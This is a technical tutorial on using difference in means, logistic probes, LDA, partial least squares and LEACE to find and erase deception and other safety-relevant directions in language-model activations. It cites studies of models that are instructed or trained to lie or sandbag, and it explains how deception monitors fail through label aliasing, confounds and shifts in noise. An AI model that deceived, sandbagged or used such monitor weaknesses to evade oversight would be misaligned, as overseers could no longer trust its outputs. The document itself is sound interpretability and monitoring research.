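# Choosing a supervised dimensionality reduction method to locate safety-relevant concepts in language model activations

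## Concept directions and the data used to find them

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The numbers in between are the model's activations. AI safety researchers study them because what a model writes isn't always a reliable guide to what produced it, and activations may contain signs of deception that the text lacks. Researchers usually collect examples with and without a concept, record the activations for each, and use a linear method to find a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. This is called supervised dimensionality reduction because it uses the examples' labels to reduce thousands of numbers per example to one or a few. Several methods can do this, and they can return quite different directions from the same data.

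### From a reply to a vector

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice. An attention module first adds information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then adds its own output (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A token's vector after a given layer is the sum of its starting embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each token's vector has 4,096 entries at every layer.

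Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used that model and 306 true statements. Each statement appears twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of a conversation) that describes the assistant as honest, and once after a prompt that describes it as deceptive. A user asks for a fact, and the assistant replies with the statement minus its last five words, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. This gives 612 replies, half labelled "honest" and half labelled "deceptive", with identical wording within each pair. Bajwa and Poesio read activations only from the reply, because the system prompt contains the label. In one of their examples, this leaves 7 of 56 tokens.

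Seven tokens produce seven vectors, but most methods take one vector per text. Token pooling reduces the many to one. The simplest rules keep the last token's vector or average all the vectors. Other rules pool the probe's scores for each token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists three: the highest single-token score, the highest average over a sliding window, and a weighted average whose weights are learned in training. The best rule varies with the concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling was best at identifying environmental content, and max pooling (the largest value in each coordinate) was best for social and governance content. Text length also matters. An average can dilute a short harmful passage in a long document, so *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) replaces the weighted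 average with the single highest-scoring token for each of the probe's attention heads.

### Directions, subspaces and covariance

After pooling, each example is one vector x of p numbers. The vectors of the n labelled examples form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and their labels form a vector y, with 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. Bajwa and Poesio fit their directions on 80% of the facts, which makes n about 490, and their p is 4,096.

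A direction is a vector w of length 1 in the same space. An example's score is its projection onto w, wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + w_p x_p, which measures how far the example lies along w. The cosine between two directions measures their agreement and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√p in size, or 0.016 here, so a cosine of 0.2 would be well above chance.

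Representing some concepts takes more than one direction. The set of all linear combinations of k directions is called a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection P = UUᵀ maps each example's activation vector x to Px, the nearest point in the subspace. The remainder, (I − P)x, is the part of x perpendicular to the subspace, where I is the identity matrix.

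The class means μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the deceptive and the honest examples, and Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the gap between them. How much examples scatter around their means is the business of the covariance matrix, a p × p table whose entry in row j and column k records how coordinates j and k vary together. From that one table one can work out the variance of the scores along any direction, as wᵀΣw. The within-class covariance, Σ_W, first subtracts from each example the mean of its own class:

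Σ_W = (1/(n − 2)) × the sum over all examples of (x − μ_class)(x − μ_class)ᵀ

Within-class variation is how much deceptive replies differ from one another, for instance in topic or phrasing, and how much honest replies do. If examples vary widely within each class along a direction, that direction can separate them poorly even when the class means are far apart.

Σ_W is hard to estimate because, with p = 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and 490 examples are too few to determine them. The estimate has zero variance in more than 3,600 independent directions, so it has no inverse, and some of the methods need one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) encountered this problem in three models and added a multiple of the identity matrix to the estimate before inverting it.

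### Scoring a direction

The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three deceptive replies score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three honest ones score 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The deceptive reply scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Chance gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the direction separates the examples well but points the wrong way. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy it doesn't need a cut-off. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it for this reason, since a cut-off that suits one method's scores or one dataset may not suit another's.

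The training score, which is measured on the examples used to find the direction, is nearly worthless here because a linear method can usually separate even randomly labelled data perfectly when there are more dimensions than examples. A held-out score is measured on examples that were not used to find the direction. Bajwa and Poesio hold out whole facts, so the honest and deceptive versions of a statement are always on the same side of the split.

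Held-out examples from the same dataset share its quirks, so a harder test is to fit the direction on source data and score it on target data built differently. Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on such tests. For deception, they use 54 examples in which the scenario determines whether a fixed answer is a lie, and 742 in which a character has a motive to lie.

### How far concepts are linear

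Searching for a concept's direction assumes that it has one. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept has its own direction, and the weak form is that some do. The strong form is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, and numbers in two-digit addition, which lie on a spiral. A circle takes two dimensions, so projecting onto a single direction cannot keep all seven days apart in their cyclic order. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) replaces global directions with thousands of regions of activation space, each with its own centre and small subspace. A broad concept such as emotion then covers several neighbouring regions.

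There is reasonably good evidence for the weak version in the case of safety-relevant concepts. The survey lists studies that found linear representations of deception, harmful behaviour, sycophancy, refusal and truthfulness. But how well a linear classifier detects a concept can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white ones with 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my disc" and "your disc", accuracy rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset.

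Theoretical arguments for linearity apply to the last layer, but researchers keep finding the clearest linear structure around the middle layers, and nobody has a settled explanation. In practice, researchers try many layers and pick one, which is another choice that can make results look better on the data used to make it than they would on new data.

### Reading, steering and erasing

Directions have three uses. Reading, or monitoring, computes the score wᵀx and flags high values without changing the model. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model generates text, to push its behaviour towards or away from the concept. Erasure replaces x with x − (wᵀx)w, which removes the projection onto w, so every example scores zero.

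Often no single direction is best for all three. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions on a continuous path from a covariance-adjusted classifier to Δμ, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. The best directions for reading had held-out AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. For truthfulness, though, the best direction for reading shifted the model's answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did. For sentiment it steered about as well as Δμ, so the loss in steering depends on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio found the same pattern as for truthfulness in deception and high-stakes situations, and the reverse in sycophancy. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated questions about real and invented entities in a small Gemma model, but adding it to the activations backfired, making the model refuse less and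 fabricate more.

Erasing a concept is difficult for a different reason, because activations can encode it redundantly. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for gender in the activations of BERT, an older language model, while it processed short biographies. A classifier could read gender as well from the subspace found by logistic regression as from the full activations, but a new classifier could still recover much of the gender information from outside that subspace. The erasure method LEACE found a different subspace that held just as much readable gender information and left almost none outside it. So even when a classifier can read a concept well from a subspace, the concept may also be encoded elsewhere, and removing the subspace may not erase the concept.

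### Where the labels come from

The quality of a direction is limited by the quality of the labels used to find it. The easiest way to get deceptive examples is to tell the model to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier detectors that differ mainly in their training data. The data include instructed lies, role-play in which a character has a reason to deceive, and replies followed by the question "Did you lie?", with activations read at the answer. The largest dataset has 129,776 replies, and the smallest is a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers yes and no. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses ten datasets, which also cover lying under pressure and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

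Instructing a model to lie produces clean labels, but the lies are rather artificial. Researchers can instead let the model reply freely and grade its replies. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, then used another language model to sort the replies. In a check on 120 responses, a human's labels matched that model's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission, so this more realistic approach introduces some label noise. For harmfulness, researchers usually label the prompts. According to Galeone and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues obtained a refusal direction in 2024 from the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

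No label isolates its concept perfectly, because anything else that differs systematically between the two groups can enter the direction. For example, a model that lies when told to is also following an instruction, so a direction found from instructed lies may partly track obedience. von Klinski and colleagues separated falsehood from obedience by asking questions such as 7 + 6, requiring the answer in square brackets, and comparing correct answers without brackets to wrong answers with them. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier detectors ranked the wrong answers as more truthful. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) raises the related concern that its detector partly tracks text about deception, even when no one is deceiving.

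Careful dataset design can break a shortcut that someone has thought of. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with the user because the user is right, so agreement alone can't predict the label. But no fitting method can separate two labels that coincide on every training example, which Jayabahu (2026) calls perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In Jayabahu's game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A detector fitted only on ally conversations could be tracking either the true bit or the answer that the game prescribes, since the two are always equal there. When this detector was tested on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned in training to lie to every rival, its AUROC for the truth on rival conversations was 0.006, which made it look as if the model had learned to hide the truth. A detector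 fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them. This second detector had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### The candidate methods

- Difference in means uses Δμ itself as the direction.
- A linear probe is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, whose weight vector serves as the direction.
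- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies Δμ by the inverse of Σ_W, which gives less weight to directions where examples of the same class scatter widely.
- Partial least squares (PLS) extracts, one after another, directions whose scores have the greatest covariance with the label. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) used it to find an axis in document vectors that none of the first three principal components reproduced.
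- Reduced-rank regression (RRR) predicts several labels at once by least squares, through a small number of shared directions.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions of greatest variance without labels. Applied to the differences within contrast pairs, such as the honest and deceptive versions of one statement, it gets its supervision from the pairing.

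## Difference in means and trained linear probes

Difference in means, the simplest of the candidate methods, subtracts one class average from the other to get Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, then scales the result to length 1. It has no settings to tune. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a classifier built on this direction a mass-mean probe, and other researchers call the method DiffMean. A logistic probe needs an optimiser to search for the weights that best predict the labels. LDA has a closed formula, like difference in means, but it aims to separate the classes, as a logistic probe does. On the same data, these methods can return almost the same direction or very different ones, depending mostly on how examples vary within each class.

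### What each method optimises

When activations are projected onto a direction w, the classes' average scores differ by wᵀΔμ, and the scores vary around those averages with within-class variance wᵀΣ_W w. Among directions of length 1, the one along Δμ gives the widest gap between the averages, because a vector's projection is longest along the vector itself. Difference in means uses this direction without taking the within-class variance into account.

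LDA maximises the squared gap relative to the scatter:

J(w) = (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣ_W w), which is largest at w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹Δμ

The inverse in LDA comes from a change of coordinates called whitening. Multiplying every activation vector by Σ_W^(−1/2) makes the within-class variance 1 in every direction. The best direction then depends only on the gap between the class means, so it is the difference in means of the whitened data. In the original coordinates, the score along this direction is ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹x. LDA is therefore difference in means after whitening, and Marks and Tegmark treat it as a variant of their mass-mean probe.

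The two directions agree when within-class noise is equal in all directions, since Σ_W⁻¹ then changes only the length of Δμ. They also agree if Δμ lies exactly along one of the noise's principal axes. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev et al., 2026) proves that they stay close if κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance, isn't too large. By Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine between them is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ), which is 0.8 for κ = 4 but about 0.2 for κ = 100. When there are too few examples to invert Σ_W, researchers add a multiple of the identity matrix to it, which also pulls the LDA direction towards Δμ.

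Logistic regression models the probability that example i is positive as pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀxᵢ − b)) and minimises

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (α/2)‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the second keeps w small. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero, so αw = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ. The derivative with respect to b is also zero, so the errors |yᵢ − pᵢ| have the same total in both classes. The direction of a penalised probe is therefore a weighted difference in means, with each example weighted by the probe's error on it. If α is very large, all the probabilities stay close to the overall share of positives, so examples in the same class have nearly equal weights and the direction is close to Δμ. If α is small, examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it get the most weight.

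The direction that a logistic regression probe learns is known in two limiting cases. If two Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix, the log-odds of the positive class are exactly ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹x plus a constant, so logistic regression with plentiful data finds the LDA direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove. If a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, unpenalised logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest empty strip between the classes. Only the few examples at the edge of the strip determine this direction. The second case is usual when there are thousands of dimensions and hundreds of examples.

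Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, compare the two methods in terms of correlation and variance. Projecting activations onto a direction gives each one a score. For balanced classes, the squared gap between the class mean scores is four times the product of the scores' total variance and their squared correlation with the label. Difference in means maximises this product, so it favours directions along which activations vary a lot, while a least-squares probe maximises only the correlation. Continuum regression is a family of methods that covers other weightings of correlation and variance.

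### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Activations for deceptive replies are 2 higher on average than those for honest replies in the first coordinate and 1 higher in the second, so Δμ = (2, 1). Within each class, the noise is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with variance 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The first coordinate has the larger shift but is much noisier.

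For Gaussian scores with equal variance in both classes, AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the class means divided by the within-class standard deviation and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Along (2, 1), scaled to length 1, the gap is √5 ≈ 2.24 and the variance is (4 × 4 + 1 × 0.25)/5 = 3.25, so d is about 1.24 and the AUROC is about 0.81.

LDA divides each entry of Δμ by that coordinate's variance, which gives (0.5, 4). Along this vector, the gap between the class means is 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5 and the variance is 0.25 × 4 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, so d = √5 and the AUROC is 0.94. The cosine between Δμ and the LDA direction is 5/√(5 × 16.25) ≈ 0.55, an angle of 56 degrees.

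The second coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the difference in means. The difference in means does worse because it gives the first coordinate, which contributes mostly noise, twice the weight of the second. LDA gives the first coordinate an eighth of the weight of the second and does slightly better than the second coordinate alone.

### Pattern and filter

Neuroscientists ran into this divergence before language model researchers did. An electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of signals. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) explains why a classifier's weights shouldn't be read as a map of where a mental process takes place. A forward model, x = as + noise, describes how a signal s appears in the measurements x, and the vector a is the signal's pattern. A backward model, ŝ = wᵀx,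 recovers the signal from the measurements, and w is the filter.

In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a strong heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly. The filter is therefore (1, −1), with equally large weights on both channels, although the pattern is (1, 0) because only the first channel contains the signal. In another example, the two class means differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. LDA gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and the resulting score has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. A surgeon who cut where the classifier weights were largest might therefore remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

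Fel and colleagues apply the same distinction to activations. Predicting activations linearly from the concept gives the pattern, and predicting the concept linearly from activations gives the filter. For a two-class label, the pattern is Δμ up to scale and the filter is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the total covariance. This filter points in the same direction as the one LDA finds, because Σ differs from Σ_W only by a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying the filter by Σ recovers the pattern, so researchers with a trained probe can estimate where the concept is written.

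In the two-dimensional example, suppose someone pushes an honest reply along the LDA direction until its LDA score has risen by the full gap of 5. The reply moves by (0.15, 1.23), whereas deceptive replies differ from honest ones by (2, 1). The LDA detector now scores the reply as fully deceptive, but the reply's first coordinate has hardly changed. Any later layer that depends on that coordinate would receive almost none of the shift, which is one reason steering often works better with the difference in means.

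Marks and Tegmark describe a related failure of logistic regression when searching for a truth direction. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it, and the feature varies freely among both true and false statements. Logistic regression then learns a weight vector tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the feature. This tilt is correct for classification and is an error only if someone reports the weight vector as the direction in which the model represents truth.

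### Erasing the pattern, erasing the filter

The distinction has an exact consequence for erasure. With the activations centred at zero, a linear edit that removes one direction has the form

x′ = x − d(gᵀx), where gᵀd = 1

Here g determines how much to subtract, and d the direction in which to subtract it. Write c for the covariance between the activations and the label. If a share π of the examples is positive, c = π(1 − π)Δμ, so c points along the difference in means. After the edit the covariance is

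Cov(x′, y) = c − d(gᵀc)

This covariance is zero only if d is parallel to c, and hence to Δμ. Any g with gᵀd = 1 then works. Fel and colleagues use this argument to show that only subtraction along the pattern removes the linear information. Erasing a unit filter direction u sets d = g = u and leaves the covariance (I − uuᵀ)c, which is zero only when the filter is parallel to the pattern.

Zero covariance with the labels matters because it means that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that this holds if and only if all the classes have the same mean, which is equivalent to zero covariance. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if every example were replaced by its class mean. If the class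 means are equal, the replaced examples are all identical, so the predictor can only make the same guess for each of them.

In the two-dimensional example, erasing the LDA direction leaves class means that differ by (1.85, −0.23). The original detector then gives every reply the same score, but a new one trained on what remains reaches an AUROC of 0.75. This explains why Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater could still read gender information in BERT outside the subspace found by logistic regression. Erasing the difference in means instead makes the class means equal, and every linear detector falls to an AUROC of 0.5.

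Since g is free, there are many edits that remove the linear information, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. It whitens the data, projects out the direction that correlates with the label, and reverses the whitening. For a two-class label this reduces to

x′ = x − Δμ · [ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ]

where μ is the overall mean. LEACE thus uses the filter to estimate how much of the concept an example contains and subtracts that amount along the pattern. Ordinary projection subtracts everything that lies along Δμ, including variation unrelated to the concept. In the example with balanced classes, projection changes an activation by 4.5 in mean squared distance and LEACE by 2.25, half as much for the same guarantee. The two edits are identical if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, a special case that *MidSteer* (2026) proves for steering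 methods that erase a concept.

LEACE's guarantee covers average loss, so it is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form", may suggest. AUROC measures ranking, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't force every linear score to an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose every honest reply scores 0, while two thirds of the deceptive replies score −1 and the rest score 2. Both classes average 0, but a random deceptive reply outscores a random honest one only a third of the time, so flipping the sign of the score gives a detector with an AUROC of 0.67. LEACE also removes at most one whitened direction for a two-class concept, and any differences between the classes other than their means remain.

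Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, a vision model, to classify birds photographed over land or water, and used LEACE during training to erase background information at layer 9. There, the original linear detector of the background fell to an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted one to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The class means had become equal while the class covariances still pointed in different directions. Within two layers, the network's nonlinear operations had made the background linearly readable again. Passing a linear test at one layer therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. Because the network kept training around the erasure, the experiment doesn't show how much information LEACE would leave in a frozen language model.

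### How far apart the directions are in practice

In real activations, the angle between a probe and the difference in means ranges from negligible to very large. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) make the widest comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise. To predict this label, they trained one logistic probe per task at each of three layers in Llama 3.1 8B and three in Qwen 2.5 7B, for 150 probes across 25 tasks. At the layers they focus on, the average held-out AUROC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

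For each probe they compared the weight vector, the pattern computed from it and the class-mean difference:

| Comparison (median) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Cosine of probe weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of folds, probe weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of folds, class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

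An unpenalised least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, so multiplying them by Σ recovers the direction of Δμ exactly. The 0.99 in the first row is therefore not very surprising, but it shows that these logistic probes behaved much like least-squares ones and that the conversion from filter to pattern works on real activations. The more important result is the cosine of 0.30 in the second row. It corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the probe's weights point far from the direction in which the two kinds of state differ.

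The last two rows concern stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar fits. Any two fits share most of their training questions, so a cosine of 0.82 means the weights depend noticeably on which questions are in the sample. They had about 70,000 states per task for Llama before balancing the classes, although states from one chain of reasoning are far from independent. The estimation error would be larger with a few hundred examples.

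Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found much closer agreement in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. Their honesty data consist of 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The system prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. Their compassion data contrast warm and dismissive replies to 50 emotional messages. For compassion, the cosine between the logistic direction and the mean difference, averaged over layers, was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 and 0.80 respectively.

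Herbster and colleagues attribute the 0.80 to overlap between honest and dishonest replies, which are harder to separate in Qwen's activations. The weighted-average form of the probe supports this explanation. How the probe weights the members of each class matters a great deal when the classes overlap, but hardly at all when they form tight, distant clusters, because any weighted average of a tight cluster's members lies near its centre. Overlap probably also explains much of the contrast with Mehrafarin and Konstas, whose two class means lie close together.

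Two other differences between the studies have the same effect. Fifty pairs of honesty replies are too few for a probe to learn to cancel the noise, so the probe stays near Δμ. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardise each coordinate before fitting, to stop a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the penalty. Standardising and then converting the weights back to the original units amounts to dividing by each coordinate's variance, so even a very heavily penalised probe would differ from Δμ.

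In Herbster and colleagues' results, the methods agree least on honesty, the concept of most interest for safety, and their agreement depends on the model. A high cosine similarity on one dataset therefore doesn't justify treating the methods as interchangeable.

### The case for each method

A trained probe detects a concept more accurately than difference in means when new data resemble the training data. Unlike difference in means, it can use coordinates that carry no information about the concept to subtract noise from those that do, as with the heartbeat channel. The gap that Sadeghi and Becker found between covariance-adjusted directions and Δμ suggests that the gain on real activations can be as large as in the two-dimensional example. Logistic regression also supplies a threshold, which Herbster and colleagues value because two of their steering methods change only the tokens on the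 wrong side of it.

But the cancellation works only if the noise stays the same. Suppose the variance of the second coordinate in the example rises from 0.25 to 4 on the target data, while Δμ doesn't change. The LDA direction from the source data relies heavily on that coordinate, so its AUROC drops from 0.94 to 0.67. Difference in means drops only from 0.81 to 0.79 and is now the better detector. Marks and Tegmark guard against this by applying the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. The uncorrected direction classified statements from other datasets about as accurately as logistic regression did in the two larger Llama 2 models they tested, but less accurately in the smallest.

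Difference in means is stable and has a clear interpretation. It depends on two averages, which are far easier to estimate than a covariance matrix or the position of a few borderline examples. It has no regularization penalty to tune, so there is one fewer setting to overfit. It also estimates the direction along which activations move when the concept changes, which is the direction required for erasure.

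That interpretation holds only if, as Fel and colleagues assume, the concept varies independently of everything else that affects the activations in the data used to estimate the direction. Suppose deceptive replies in a dataset also tend to be longer. Then Δμ is the sum of a deception part and a length part, and averaging over more examples won't remove the length part. If length also varies widely within each class, it predicts the label less reliably, so a trained probe gives it less weight. Difference in means makes no such adjustment, so the dataset has to control for length. The length part cancels in the subtraction if deceptive and honest replies have the same average length or come in pairs that match in length.

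## Partial least squares, between difference in means and least squares

Difference in means ignores how examples vary within each class. LDA corrects for all of that variation, including the parts that a few hundred examples can't estimate reliably. Partial least squares (PLS) starts from the difference in means and adds corrections one at a time, so it can be stopped partway. With enough corrections, it reaches the least-squares solution, which points in the same direction as LDA. PLS is best known from chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurements, where a typical problem is to predict a concentration from spectra when there are far more wavelengths than samples.

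### The algorithm for one label

First subtract from each activation coordinate its average over the n examples, and do the same for the label. From here on, X and y stand for the centred versions. PLS then repeats a short cycle, given here much as in Castelli, Gannaz and Marteau (2024), in *A non-asymptotic upper bound in prediction for the PLS estimator*:

1. Compute w = Xᵀy and scale it to length 1. Each entry of w is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the label.
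2. Compute the scores t = Xw, one number per example.
3. Regress the label on the scores, which gives a slope b = yᵀt / tᵀt, and regress every coordinate on the scores, which gives a vector of slopes p = Xᵀt / tᵀt.
4. Deflate the activations: replace X with X − tpᵀ, which removes from every coordinate whatever the scores can predict.
5. Return to step 1 with the deflated X.

Each pass produces one component. The w in step 1 is the unit vector whose scores have the greatest covariance with the label, because that covariance is proportional to the projection wᵀ(Xᵀy). Deflation prevents the second pass from returning the same w and makes each new set of scores uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

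After K passes, the predicted label is the average label plus b₁t₁ + … + b_K t_K. Every tₖ is a linear function of the original activations, so the sum of these terms can be written as βᵀx for a single vector β. A PLS model with ten components and one label therefore still predicts the concept's label from a single direction.

### For two classes, the first component is the difference in means

Suppose a share π of the examples is positive. The centred label is then 1 − π for each of the πn positive examples and −π for each of the (1 − π)n negative ones. These values sum to zero, so centring the activations doesn't affect the product, and

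Xᵀy = πn(1 − π)μ₁ − (1 − π)nπμ₀ = nπ(1 − π)Δμ

The factor in front of Δμ is positive, so scaling to length 1 removes it. The first PLS direction is therefore exactly the difference in means, whether or not the classes are balanced. Published results about the difference in means also apply to PLS with one component.

Chemists call PLS with class labels PLS discriminant analysis, or PLS-DA. Brereton and Lloyd (2014), in *Partial least squares discriminant analysis*, wrote that most of its users understood it poorly after nearly 20 years. They showed that for two classes of equal size, PLS-DA with one component assigns each example to the nearer class mean, and with all components it classifies like LDA. With unequal classes, the usual cut-off, a predicted label of one half, moves from the midpoint between the class means towards the smaller class's mean, but the direction and its AUROC stay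 the same. *Partial least squares for discrimination* discusses why a method designed for regression should be good at finding groups. For two groups, the short answer is that covariance with the label is proportional to the gap between the group means, as shown above.

If the activations are standardised first, the first PLS direction is generally no longer parallel to Δμ, because standardising amounts to dividing each entry of Δμ by that coordinate's variance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δμ = (2, 1) and the within-class variances are 4 and 0.25. For balanced classes the total variances are 5 and 0.5, so standardising moves the first PLS direction from (2, 1) to (0.4, 2), a turn of 52 degrees. The AUROC rises from 0.81 to 0.94, almost the same as LDA's.

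Standardising works so well there only because the noise in the two coordinates is independent. It can't cancel noise that several coordinates share. It is also easy to standardise by accident, because the PLS routine in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, does so by default. Two people who both report "the first PLS component" of the same activations may therefore have quite different directions if only one of them standardised.

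### What the later components do

The neuroimaging example, in which channel 2 records only the heartbeat that contaminates channel 1, shows how a second PLS component can correct the first. The class means differ only in channel 1, so the first PLS direction is (1, 0), and its scores contain both the signal and the heartbeat. Deflation removes from channel 2 the part that these scores predict. The remainder covaries negatively with the label, because a high score is weaker evidence of the signal when the heartbeat is strong. The second weight vector is therefore (0, −1), and the final regression combines the two into a direction proportional to (1, −1), which recovers the signal exactly. The second component corrects for the heartbeat, so it should not be interpreted as another aspect of the signal.

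PLS weight vectors are perpendicular to one another, and for a two-class label the first lies along the difference in class means, Δμ. Every later weight vector wₖ therefore satisfies wₖᵀΔμ = 0, so the two classes have the same average activation along it. In a deception dataset, a later component might describe topic or phrasing that contaminates the first component's scores, but it does not represent a second kind of deception.

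The later scores do separate the classes, because PLS computes them from deflated activations. In the two-dimensional example, the second weight vector is proportional to (−1, 2). The class means coincide along this direction, and the AUROC is 0.5. But the second set of scores, written in terms of the original activations, is a projection onto (−1, 7), with an AUROC of 0.81. Scikit-learn returns both kinds of vector, as "weights" and "rotations", so anyone who extracts "the second PLS direction" for steering or monitoring needs to know which one they have.

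Extra components can be even harder to interpret when there are several labels. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (2025) describes a case where a matrix X, which corresponds to the activations, and a matrix of responses Y share only two underlying signals, yet three components stand out from the noise. The paper warns that components that come from structure outside the shared signal are uninformative and should ideally be filtered out.

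### The Krylov subspace

Write Σ for the total covariance of the activations. After the first pass, the covariance between the deflated activations and the label is proportional to Δμ − cΣΔμ for some number c. The second weight vector is thus a combination of Δμ and ΣΔμ. The third adds Σ²Δμ, and so on. All combinations of

Δμ, ΣΔμ, Σ²Δμ, …, Σ^(K−1)Δμ

form what mathematicians call a Krylov subspace. Castelli and colleagues credit Helland with the proof, in 1990, that the first K weight vectors span exactly this space. Krämer, in *On the Shrinkage Behavior of Partial Least Squares Regression*, takes it as the definition of the method: PLS with K components is least squares with β restricted to the Krylov subspace.

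Multiplying a vector by Σ scales its component along each principal axis by the variance along that axis, so ΣΔμ is the difference in means tilted towards the noisiest directions. Subtracting some of ΣΔμ from Δμ tilts the result away from those directions. In the two-dimensional example, ΣΔμ is (10.5, 1.5), and 5.5Δμ − ΣΔμ = (0.5, 4), which is exactly the LDA direction. PLS finds this direction by multiplying by the covariance matrix, without inverting it.

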